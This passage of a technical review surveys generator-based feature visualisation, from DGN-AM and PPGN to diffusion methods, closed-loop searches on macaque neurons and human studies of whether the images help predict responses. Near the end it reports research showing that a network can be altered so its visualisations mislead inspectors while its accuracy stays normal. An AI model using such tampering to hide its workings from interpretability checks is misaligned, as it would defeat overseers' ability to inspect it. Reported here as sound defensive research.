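Dosovitskiy and Brox had also trained generators for other layers. Nguyen and colleagues compared codes from two convolutional layers, the third and fifth, and two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. The convolutional layers gave images full of repeated fragments, while the fully connected layers gave much more coherent images, with the best coming from fc6.

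Activation maximisation works better with fc6 codes than with convolutional codes, even though convolutional layers keep more detail and allow far better reconstructions of photographs. In a reconstruction, the code comes from a real photograph, so its parts already fit together, whereas activation maximisation has to build the whole code from scratch. Each convolutional feature describes a small patch of the image, and the search adjusts the patches independently, so no single number in the code determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. Features in fc6 depend on the entire image and carry information about the number, size and position of objects. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that convolutional codes have many more dimensions and are harder to optimise. Their comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

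The generator was trained only on ImageNet, but it worked well for an AlexNet trained on photographs of 205 types of places. It also produced recognisable but less sharp pictures for a network that classifies human actions in video. That network differed from CaffeNet in both architecture and training images.

To isolate the effect of architecture, Nguyen and colleagues visualised two other ImageNet classifiers, the 22-layer GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worst for ResNet, which differs most from CaffeNet. Both networks classify ImageNet accurately, so poor classification doesn't explain the decline. The generator may suit networks that resemble its encoder, or gradients may become less useful as they pass back through more layers. Either explanation fits, because GoogLeNet and ResNet are both deeper than CaffeNet. A blurrier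 picture for one network than for another is therefore not evidence that the first network learned vaguer features.

### What DGN-AM's images revealed

One hidden unit in a scene-classification network was already known to detect television screens. The images DGN-AM synthesised for it also included people on television. However, DGN-AM produced poor images of human and animal faces, even for units that respond to them.

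For the video network, Nguyen and colleagues synthesised a 160-frame sequence for each action. The frames did not follow each other smoothly, which suggested that the network ignored their order. To test this, they shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's classification hardly changed.

The method can also show how a unit changes during training. Early on, images for the "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue ocean, but after about 300,000 training steps the images showed the trunks. Images became clearer during the first 200,000 steps, as the network's accuracy on new photographs rose. Networks that were trained on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet, and had memorised their training photographs, produced recognisable but worse images. Within a single network, however, the clarity of a class's images was unrelated to how accurately the network recognised that class, and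 the classes it recognised least accurately still had clear images.

Searching for an image that activates two units at once usually fails if the objective simply adds their activations, because the search concentrates on whichever unit is easier to activate. Nguyen and colleagues penalised the difference between the two:

$$\max_z \; \Phi_a(G(z)) + \Phi_b(G(z)) - \lambda\|z\| - \gamma\,|\Phi_a(G(z)) - \Phi_b(G(z))|.$$

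Combining "goldfish" with "brambling", a small bird, gave a red brambling. Combining "American lobster" with "candles" gave an image of people eating lobster at a table. The lobster unit evidently responded to served lobster as well as to the animal, which the image synthesised for that unit alone had not shown.

### Why the images looked alike

DGN-AM usually produces nearly the same image for a unit, whatever code it starts from. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced close-ups of two or three flowers against a green background, from slightly different angles. The nine training photographs that most strongly activated the unit looked similar, but most cardoon photographs did not. Someone who saw only the synthetic images would underestimate the range of images the unit responds to.

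Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for a maximum with a procedure that moves from one plausible image to another. They call the resulting family of methods PPGN. It starts from the probability of an image x given a class c, which Bayes' rule splits into two factors:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x).$$

The first factor is the image prior. The second, the condition, comes from the target network. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient also has two parts:

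$$\nabla \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(c \mid x).$$

A Langevin sampler follows this gradient in small steps and adds noise, as in the update that Jalal and colleagues later used for faces. The exact algorithm then accepts or rejects each new image, but this requires the value of p(x), which is unknown. PPGN accepts every step. It also gives each part of the update its own multiplier:

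$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

The ε₁ term makes the image look more like a photograph of anything, the ε₂ term makes it look more like the class, and the random noise N(0, ε₃²) helps the search reach different images. Earlier methods are special cases. Setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0) follows the classifier alone, which leads to the fooling images described earlier. DGN-AM applies the same kind of update to the code z, with settings of (λ, 1, 0) and a normal distribution as the prior. The gradient of that prior's logarithm is −z, so each step multiplies the code by 1 − λ. Because DGN-AM has no noise and its prior has a single peak at zero, it is unlikely to move away from the first good image it finds.

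PPGN uses the logarithm of the class probability for the condition. Many earlier methods maximised the class's raw score, which can rise while the scores of other classes rise too. The probability itself is a poor objective because its gradient contains the probability as a factor, so the gradient almost vanishes when the search starts far from the class. Taking the logarithm removes this factor from the gradient.

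### Estimating the prior with a denoiser

The formula for p(x) is unknown, but the update needs only the gradient of log p(x). A denoising autoencoder can estimate this. It is a network R trained to recover clean data after someone has added Gaussian noise with variance σ². If the noise is small and the network is good enough,

$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The denoiser moves an unlikely input towards more likely ones, so its correction points in the direction of the gradient of log p(x). For example, suppose the data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, for which this gradient is −x. The best denoiser is then R(x) = x/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.1 and x = 2, it returns about 1.980. Dividing the correction of −0.0198 by σ² = 0.01 gives −1.98, close to the true gradient of −2.

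PPGN absorbs σ² into ε₁. In the version that searches latent codes, each step is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon_1 (R(z_t) - z_t) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(c \mid G(z_t))}{\partial z_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

Nguyen and colleagues first trained a separate seven-layer denoiser on fc6 codes, but it modelled them poorly. A better solution was to build the denoiser R from the generator G and encoder E they already had. The generator turns a code z into an image, and the encoder turns that image into a new code, so R(z) = E(G(z)). Even if z is unlike the code of any photograph, the generator tends to produce a fairly realistic image, whose code is more plausible than z.

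The table compares the variants. The h in the names stands for the latent code, and "moving" means changing from one image of the class to a clearly different one.

| Variant | Source of the prior | ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Denoiser for pixels | 1, 10⁵, 25.6 | Images become blurry and hardly move in hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM, rerun for the comparison | No learned prior for codes | 0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷ | Better images, but little movement |
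| PPGN-h | Separate denoiser for codes | 10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵ | Much like DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained with noise | 10⁻⁵, 1, noise as in training | Better images and the fastest movement |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained without noise | 10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷ | Best images, slightly slower movement |

Nguyen and colleagues chose the noiseless joint variant for their main results. Its generator was trained with the same three losses as the DeePSim generator, so the improvement over DGN-AM comes from the ε₁ term. When they set ε₁ to zero, the search stayed at an image of one planetarium. At 10⁻⁵ it moved between images of different planetariums, and at much larger values it drifted to images of no particular class.

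These settings were chosen by how the results looked, and they are far from the derivation. A Langevin sampler uses the same step size for the prior and the condition, and the variance of its noise is twice that step, so with ε₂ = 1, ε₃ should be about 1.4. Noise of 10⁻¹⁷ is too small to change a code entry near 1, even in 64-bit arithmetic. The denoising formula also assumes training with noise. This variant was trained without it, although its generator tolerated noise of up to 20% of the average activation. The images are therefore not a random sample from p(x | c) and can't be used to estimate how often each kind of picture occurs in the class.

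### How varied the images became

To show the range of images for one class, Nguyen and colleagues ran ten searches of 200 steps each and recorded all 2,000 images. They discarded those with a class probability below 0.97 and picked 400 of the rest at random. For "volcano", these included dormant and erupting volcanoes, single and double peaks, glaciers, forests and night skies.

They also measured quality and variety over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table compares PPGN with AC-GAN, a GAN that takes a class label and had previously produced the largest ImageNet images. Inception is a separate classifier. The last column counts the classes whose generated images were more varied than the real images in ImageNet's least varied class.

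| Images | Size in pixels | Correctly classified by Inception | Classes with enough variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 829 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | 847 |

PPGN used AlexNet to guide image generation, so Inception's 59.6% accuracy shows that most of the images contain features a different classifier also associates with the class. This is weaker evidence that people would recognise them. PPGN improved on AC-GAN only in quality, and at the same image size it had enough variety in 77 fewer classes.

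The condition can be any differentiable network. With a scene classifier, PPGN produced images of alleys and hotel rooms, which are not ImageNet classes. It could also fill a 100×100-pixel hole in a photograph, using the class as the condition and an extra loss to penalise mismatches with the visible pixels. The filled-in content was often right but did not always line up with its surroundings, presumably because fc6 encodes global structure better than local detail.

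### Hidden unit 196 and the face-like houses

Variety is most useful for hidden units, which have no class name. Unit 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer was already known as a face detector. PPGN's images for it showed human faces from several angles, with and without hats, as well as masks and dog faces. Others only vaguely resembled faces, such as houses with windows like eye sockets, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch.

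A single DGN-AM image could not have shown this range, and someone looking for photographs of faces would probably not have thought of houses. The images suggest that the unit responds to a rough arrangement of parts and not only to faces. One can test this prediction by showing the network real photographs of houses with such windows.

### Captions and the return of fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the classifier with LRCN, a network that writes captions for photographs, and searched for an image to which LRCN would give a chosen caption. This turned PPGN into a text-to-image generator without further training. It could distinguish a red car from a blue one, and a pile of oranges from a few oranges. The pictures were worse than those for single classes, and the method often failed for people and giraffes, which are not ImageNet categories.

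For some captions, the search found images that LRCN scored highly but people could not recognise. These were fooling images, like those from pixel search, even though the generator was trained on photographs and its codes had a learned prior. The generator makes such images rarer but doesn't exclude them, because the search can still reach codes unlike those used in training.

The paper gives three possible reasons why captions are harder. A caption's 10 to 15 words all constrain the image at once, so their gradients may conflict. LRCN may be easy to fool because it was trained only to describe photographs, not to reject other images. The signal also has to pass back through two networks, LRCN and the AlexNet that supplies its features. Nguyen and colleagues did not test these reasons separately.

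### Diffusion models take over from the GAN

Work on activation maximisation slowed after these papers. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, attribute this partly to images that were hard to interpret, and say that the field had largely moved to attribution methods, which mark the parts of a photograph that influenced a decision. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, describe current visualisations as often unrecognisable and full of repetitive patterns. Their method seeks clearer images by matching distributions instead of searching a generator's codes. Other researchers still used a generator, but chose a diffusion model instead of a GAN.

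**Searching the noise and the prompt.** The closest counterpart to DGN-AM is the method of Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with its weights fixed. A diffusion model can run without adding fresh randomness at each step, and its image then depends only on the initial noise z_T and the text inputs. The search changes all of these:

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} \Phi_h\big(G(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\big).$$

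Here C_t is the vector for the prompt at denoising step t, ∅_t is the vector for an empty prompt, and G is the whole denoising process. The gradient passes back through every step. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recalculates many of them as needed.

The starting point of the search matters, so Augustin and colleagues used a vision-language model to list the objects in the training photographs that activate the unit most. They generated pictures of each object and started from the object whose pictures activated the unit most on average. In one ImageNet classifier, they visualised four units that all seemed to respond to water. Each unit responded most strongly to a particular kind of water and only weakly to the images made for the other three. These weak responses test whether the units differ, whereas the strong responses are expected because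 the search requires each image to activate its own unit.

The same search can start from the reconstruction of a photograph and raise or lower a unit's activation while mostly preserving the main object. For one unit linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand. Comparing the two pictures identifies the feature more directly than an image built from scratch, because they differ in little else.

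**Searching text.** *Diffexplainer* (2024) searches only the text input. It looks for a vector t in the space of text embeddings that makes a text-to-image model G activate the unit:

$$\hat t = \arg\max_t \Phi_h(G(t)).$$

The result need not correspond to any words, whereas DEXTER restricts the search to real ones. It starts from a sentence with gaps, and BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, proposes a word for each gap. The search changes vectors placed before the sentence, which influence BERT's choices, while BERT, Stable Diffusion and the target network stay fixed. Because one can't take a small gradient step from one word to another, the method uses a standard approximation that lets gradients pass through the choice of word.

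The gradient that reached the vectors was often too weak. DEXTER therefore remembers the words that have given the highest average activations and trains BERT's output towards them as well. Without this extra objective, the search usually failed. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many the classifier assigned to the class:

| Prompt | Classes with irrelevant key features | Classes with relevant key features |
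|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43 | 86 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41 | 79 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33 | 48 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |
| DEXTER without the extra objective | 16 | 8 |

DEXTER did little better than the class name alone for classes that the classifier recognises by relevant features. It helped mainly where the classifier relied on features such as the background, which the class name doesn't mention. Results varied greatly between classes. Finding a prompt took about ten minutes per class. DEXTER and DiffExplainer also scored above DGN-AM on an automatic measure of image quality, as expected from a newer generator.

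**Sampling instead of searching.** Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that prompts can only produce what text can steer, and many features have no name. Their method, EnergyDPS, returns to PPGN's idea of multiplying an image prior by a condition. It aims to draw images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x) \exp(\beta s(x)),$$

where s(x) is the activation and β sets its influence. Zhou and colleagues proved that this choice has a special property. Among all distributions of images with at least a given average activation, q is the closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

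Suppose 70% of images have an activation of 0, 20% have 1 and 10% have 2. With β = 1, multiplying each share by exp(s) and rescaling gives about 35%, 27% and 37%. The average activation rises from 0.4 to about 1.02, but all three kinds of image remain. A search for the maximum would return only images with an activation of 2. Keeping only photographs above a threshold would drop the weaker ones abruptly, and a small change in the threshold could change what the feature appears to represent.

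Diffusion models include a denoiser trained at every level of noise, which PPGN had to approximate. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy image x_i, calculates the activation for x̂₀, and adds a multiple of its gradient with respect to x_i to the ordinary denoising step. The target network therefore guides the image while the diffusion model produces it, without a search for a single best code.

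Zhou and colleagues visualise features from a transcoder instead of single units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to express a layer's activity as combinations of a small number of more specific features. The researchers trained theirs on one layer of the vision model DINOv3 and compared three methods on 100 of its features, using settings that gave similar activations across methods. Four people rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept. EnergyDPS scored 2.92, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, which maximises activation without a generator. Two AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest.

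The study is small and includes neither DGN-AM nor PPGN, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the diffusion model and how much from sampling. EnergyDPS is slower than MACO and uses more memory. Zhou and colleagues warn that a prior based on natural images may hide unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses. For DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues had addressed a similar concern by visualising networks trained on altered images.

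All the successors in this table still pass the target network's gradient through a generated image, with the generator's weights fixed.

| Method | What changes during the search | What keeps the image realistic |
|---|---|---|
| DGN-AM, 2016 | fc6 code | DeePSim generator, limits on the code |
| PPGN, 2016 | fc6 code | DeePSim-type generator, learned prior for codes |
| DiG-IN, 2023 | Initial noise and text vectors | Stable Diffusion |
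| DiffExplainer, 2024 | Text vector | Text-to-image diffusion model |
| DEXTER, 2025 | Vectors that determine the words of a prompt | Stable Diffusion, real words |
| EnergyDPS, 2026 | Noisy image at each denoising step | Diffusion model |

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside the diffusion model itself. It optimises the compressed image the model works on so that it strongly activates a chosen feature at one denoising step. The search starts from an image the model generated while the same feature was artificially strengthened. The method adds the usual amount of noise for that step, and a decoder turns the optimised result into a visible image.

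## Whether a visualisation reflects the unit or the generator

A generator trained on photographs tends to draw whole objects in natural colours. If DGN-AM returns a centred table lamp, the unit may respond to whole lamps, or it may respond only to the texture of a lampshade, with the generator supplying the rest. In the two-pixel example, the generator made the second pixel twice as bright as the first.

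To separate the unit's influence on a visualisation from the generator's, researchers have either kept the generator and changed what the unit has learned, or kept the unit and changed the generator.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues kept the same generator but trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture. Each network learned 2,000 classes, made up of the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered ImageNet photographs. For one network, they cut each photograph into quarters and randomly rearranged them. For another, they swapped the colour channels, so that red, green and blue became blue, red and green. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

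Nguyen and colleagues then ran DGN-AM on both groups of units in each network. Units for ordinary classes often gave coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp details. Units for altered classes gave cut-up, wrongly coloured or washed-out objects, depending on the network. If the generator alone determined arrangement, colour and sharpness, the two groups would have looked the same. They judged the difference only by eye.

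Training a network to tell ordinary photographs from cut-up ones, as in the control, encourages its units to respond to the arrangement of parts. An ordinary classifier never sees a cut-up bird, and some of its units may respond to one just as strongly as to a whole bird. For such a unit, activation doesn't favour either image, so the generator determines which one the search produces. The experiment therefore shows that a unit's strong preference can override the generator, but not that everything in the picture affects the unit's activation.

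The generator could also have memorised its training photographs. To check, Nguyen and colleagues looked for each synthetic image's closest photograph of the same class, comparing first pixels and then the features of CaffeNet's layers. They found no sign of copying.

Some pairs of classes gave almost identical pictures, but the photographs that most strongly activated these units also looked alike, so the similarity may come from the units rather than from a lack of variety in the generator. Impalas had longer horns than hartebeests in both the photographs and the synthetic images, while Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both. Maximising the class probability instead of the raw score favours features that the two classes don't share. This produced distinct patterns for the two elephants, although Nguyen and colleagues call the result preliminary.

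### Classes without a typical view

For some classes, DGN-AM does not show a whole object. Dog units often produced patches of fur, and the school bus unit produced a bus off to one side. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator caused this. They took five such classes and, for each one, moved all the photographs with a typical (canonical) view into a new class. They then enlarged the small classes with altered copies of their photographs and trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

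Units trained on the typical views now gave typical pictures: a whole bus with wheels and windows, an Irish terrier standing, a tabby cat from the front. Units trained on the remaining photographs gave the same kind of partial or off-centre pictures as before. The generator could therefore produce a whole bus for a unit trained on typical views.

The original classes contained few typical views, as the table shows.

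| Visualisation usually typical | Typical photographs | Visualisation usually not typical | Typical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brambling | 49% | Cup | 18% |
| Beacon | 39% | Hartebeest | 6% |
| Table lamp | 31% | Irish terrier | 4% |
| Lipstick | 29% | Tabby cat | 3% |
| Joystick | 19% | School bus | 2% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a picture without a typical view reflects a varied class. The percentages fit this, but joystick and cup differ by only one point and only one of them gets pictures with a typical view, so something else must matter too. A picture with a typical view also may not reflect a uniform class. Only 31% of the table lamp photographs show a typical view, yet the synthetic images usually do. The unit may respond most strongly to that view, or the generator may produce it most easily.

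### From artificial units to living neurons

A neuron in an animal's brain can't be retrained on altered photographs, and the search can use only its firing rate. In a closed-loop experiment, the animal looks at generated images while electrodes record the neuron, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the firing rates to generate the next set of codes. Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream, their version of this method, on artificial units because this let them compare the generated images with more photographs than any animal could view.

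The XDream experiments covered 100 units from each of four layers in seven networks. One network classified places and the others classified objects. After 10,000 generated images, XDream had beaten both the best of 10,000 random photographs and the best of all 1.4 million photographs in 26 of the 28 layers. The exceptions were the early layers of two networks from the Inception family.

Real neurons respond differently each time the same image is shown. Xiao and Kreiman imitated this by drawing spike counts at random, with an average that depended on the unit's activation. Even when a good image produced only about five spikes, XDream found images that activated around half of the units more strongly than any photograph did, in all but the deepest layer tested.

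These results measure activation, but an image that strongly activates a unit could still owe much of its content to the generator. Xiao and Kreiman tested this more directly in two ways. First, they retrained the DeePSim generator on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. It worked about equally well for object and place classifiers, so the search does not depend on the generator and the unit being trained on the same kind of photograph. Second, they built units whose preferences they knew. One type responded to a pattern inside a central circle and was suppressed by the same pattern in the surrounding ring. In XDream's images, the pattern stayed inside the circle and changed size with it. For a unit that preferred horizontal patterns in the centre and vertical ones around it, the search recovered both preferences. The generator did not turn these simple patterns into objects, though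 this may not hold for units with more complicated preferences.

In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), Rose, Johnson and colleagues ran more than 250 closed-loop searches in two macaques. They used the DeePSim generator with CMA-ES and recorded from three stages of visual processing: the border of areas V1 and V2, where visual signals first reach the cortex, then V4, then inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. Depending on the area and the animal, the final images evoked more activity than the first ones in 71 to 97% of the searches. In 55 to 97%, the final images also evoked more activity than reference images chosen because they already excited the site. Responses to the reference images fell slightly during the sessions, so the neurons had not simply become more active.

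Searches using sites at the V1/V2 border often produced colourless contours. Searches using sites in inferotemporal cortex produced shapes that resembled faces, bodies and fruit, such as rounded pink outlines around dark, eye-like spots. Because every search used the same generator, the differences between areas must come from the neurons, but a feature that appears in every area's images could still come from the generator.

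### One neuron and two generators

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at the same neuronal recording site, one with DeePSim and one with BigGAN. Features that appear in both results are less likely to be artefacts of either generator.

The DeePSim generator tends to produce textures without clear objects, and about 500 dimensions of its latent space account for nearly all the variation in its images. BigGAN produces photorealistic objects, and its images are much closer to ImageNet photographs, with an FID of about 10 against 197 for DeePSim. But DeePSim reconstructed random photographs much more faithfully, whereas BigGAN tended to produce something like an object whatever the target was.

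Each session recorded from one site in V1, V4 or posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT) in one of two macaques. Most sites picked up a small group of neurons instead of a single cell. The animal kept its gaze fixed while images appeared for 100 milliseconds each. Images from the two searches were mixed together, so changes in alertness or recording quality affected both equally. Each image's score was the average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Both searches used CMA-ES, with step sizes that Wang and Ponce had chosen using artificial units. They counted a search as successful if firing in two consecutive rounds was significantly higher than in the first two (P < 0.01).

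| Area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The final firing rates show the same pattern as the counts, which could mislead on their own because BigGAN's first images already evoked more activity than DeePSim's in all three areas and so left less room for improvement. DeePSim's images evoked higher final rates in V1 and V4. In PIT, at the 61 sites where both searches succeeded, the average final responses were almost identical, at 0.821 and 0.820 of each site's maximum. BigGAN was faster in PIT, taking about 18 rounds to reach 80% of the increase, compared with 22 for DeePSim.

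At two PIT sites, the DeePSim and BigGAN searches produced different images that shared a visual feature. At the first site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass. The curve of the bird's neck resembled the edge of the surface, and the two images evoked similar firing rates. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have concluded that the site responded to birds. At the second site, BigGAN produced a dark rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

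Wang and Ponce checked whether such examples were typical. To map the parts of the image that seem to matter, they measured how well AlexNet's features at each position in a 13 by 13 grid predicted the firing rate. Maps from the two searches at the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites. They also compared whole images using another network's features. The average similarity was 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for pairs from different sites. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The gap in image similarity is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a shared part will not be obvious in every pair.

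One site might respond to such different pictures because it responds to several unrelated things, or because both pictures contain the same local feature. Wang and Ponce favour the local feature, but accept that unrelated preferences may contribute during some periods of the response.

**Artificial units favoured DeePSim.** When Wang and Ponce ran the same paired searches on artificial units, DeePSim reached higher activations at every layer, even in the output units, which classify objects. This held for both gradient and evolutionary methods. The gap narrowed in the last layers of the network they examined most closely, but it did not close, as it had in PIT. Wang and Ponce attribute the preference to image classifiers' tendency to rely on texture.

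DeePSim's greater flexibility is another possible cause, since a generator that can produce more kinds of image gives the search more ways to raise the activation. Wang and Ponce reject this explanation for the cortex because greater flexibility should have favoured DeePSim in every area, including PIT. Their argument doesn't apply to the artificial units, where DeePSim did better throughout. Even in PIT, a preference for objects could have offset DeePSim's advantage.

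The generators also differ in the timing of the responses they evoke, which the average firing rate does not show. In PIT, DeePSim's images evoked more activity between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's evoked more from 110 milliseconds onwards. A search might therefore favour a different generator depending on whether it scored only the early or only the late part of the response. Most artificial vision networks have no comparable time course.

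**Whether the search reached a peak.** An image can also misrepresent a neuron because the search stopped too early. In follow-up experiments with four macaques, Wang and Ponce moved away from BigGAN's final code z\* along a direction v and recorded the firing rate

$$r(\alpha) = f(G(z^* + \alpha v)),$$

where f is the neuron's response and α is the distance moved. If z\* is at a peak, the rate should fall on both sides. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions that affected it gave such a bell-shaped curve, and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. A bell-shaped curve shows a peak among the images BigGAN can produce. The neuron might respond more strongly to an image outside that range.

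The main limitation, which the paper states, is that the generators differ in architecture, training objective and the features they represent, so the experiment can't determine which difference explains why DeePSim suited V1 and why BigGAN suited PIT better than V1. The labels "texture" and "object" are also loose, because DeePSim can produce more structured objects when guided to. Wang and Ponce propose varying one property of the generator at a time, and extending the method to diffusion models and to areas farther forward in the inferotemporal cortex. They recommend using more than one generator in such experiments to avoid mistaking one generator's artefacts for a property of the neuron.

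Feature visualisation can also be done without a generator. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* optimises from noise to find the input that would most excite a single voxel, a small block of human brain tissue in a scan. This avoids a generator's biases, but the resulting images are more likely to be unnatural.

### Whether the images help people predict a unit's response

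The most direct test of a visualisation is whether people can use it to predict how a unit will respond. The main studies that ran this test used the method from *Feature Visualization*, which optimises the image directly, without a generator, so their results apply only indirectly to DGN-AM and its successors.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a unit more. As a guide, participants saw either synthetic images or photographs that activated the unit very strongly or very weakly. The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any guide, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance.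 In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople, and choosing units with especially clear visualisations made no significant difference.

Photographs have an advantage here because the pictures to be judged are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that people usually want to know how a network responds to natural images. The study leaves open how other visualisation methods would perform. A generator's more natural pictures might narrow the gap, or might add misleading details. The human ratings of EnergyDPS's images don't answer this, because the raters were not predicting activations.

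Supporters of synthetic images argue that photographs can't separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it, such as a lawn mower from the grass. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim. It showed people two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which version activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eye should choose the version where the eye is visible.

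Participants were right about 68% of the time with synthetic images, 66 to 67% with other guides such as photographs, and 60% with no guide. A simple rule, keeping the most prominent object visible, scored 63%. Synthetic images helped a little, but had no clear advantage over the other guides in revealing what causes a unit to respond. The experiment tested only one network and squares of one size. Generator-based images could be worse at revealing causes, because a generator trained on photographs in which mowers stand on grass may draw the grass even if the unit ignores it. Repeating the test with DGN-AM's images would show whether this misleads people.

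*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the comparison to nine networks and more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from almost a decade earlier. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two networks by using photographs from about the 1st and 99th percentiles of activation instead of those with the most extreme activations. Performance with synthetic images as a guide fell almost to chance.

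This last result points to a weakness that generator-based methods probably share. DGN-AM also searches for the strongest activation, so its images show what activates a unit most and may reveal little about what activates it moderately. PPGN and EnergyDPS aim for a wider range of images, which could help, but none of these studies tested either method.

### When a visualisation can be wrong

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network could behave normally on photographs while its visualisations showed something else. They built one that did. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts. A small extra classifier E outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant k, one can write the new unit as

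$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E)).$$

If k = 100, a photograph of feathers might have F = 8 and D = 1. Since E = 1, the first term is max(0, −99) = 0 and the second is 8, so A responds like the feather unit. During visualisation E = 0, which makes the feather term zero and leaves A = D, so the search produces an image of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced every visualisation in the last layer of Inception-V1 this way, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their classifier separated photographs from synthetic images with more than 99% accuracy, partly because pixel-based searches start from noise. Images from a good generator would be harder to detect, although DeePSim's images are still far from photographs by FID.

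A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that become active only when the activation exceeds any value that photographs produce. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made all 512 visualisations nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. It should also work against generator-based searches, because their images can produce activations above the natural range, as XDream's image for the goldfish unit did.

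Both methods require someone to tamper with the network. To look for a similar problem in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception-V1 processes photographs and synthetic images of the same class. They measured the similarity of their activations at each layer, on a scale where 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for a photographed cat than the activations for a photographed aeroplane were. The score rose only in the last third of the layers.

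This test used pixel-based images, so the scores do not apply to DGN-AM. A generator trained on photographs might do better in the early layers, where units respond to edges and textures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on every new visualisation method. It can provide evidence that a method is unreliable but cannot prove that one is reliable.

The theoretical argument by Geirhos and colleagues is broader, because it applies to any method that only looks for extremes. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them, and wants to predict the unit's activation for a new image. Guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half the distance between the two values. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller worst-case error. Nor does the information guarantee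 a correct answer about whether the new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

For example, the functions x and x²⁰, with x between 0 and 1, are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, and have the same values at those points. At x = 0.8, however, the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.01. If we knew the function was a straight line, its values at the two endpoints would determine it. With two or more input numbers, the lowest and highest points would not determine the function even if we knew it was linear.

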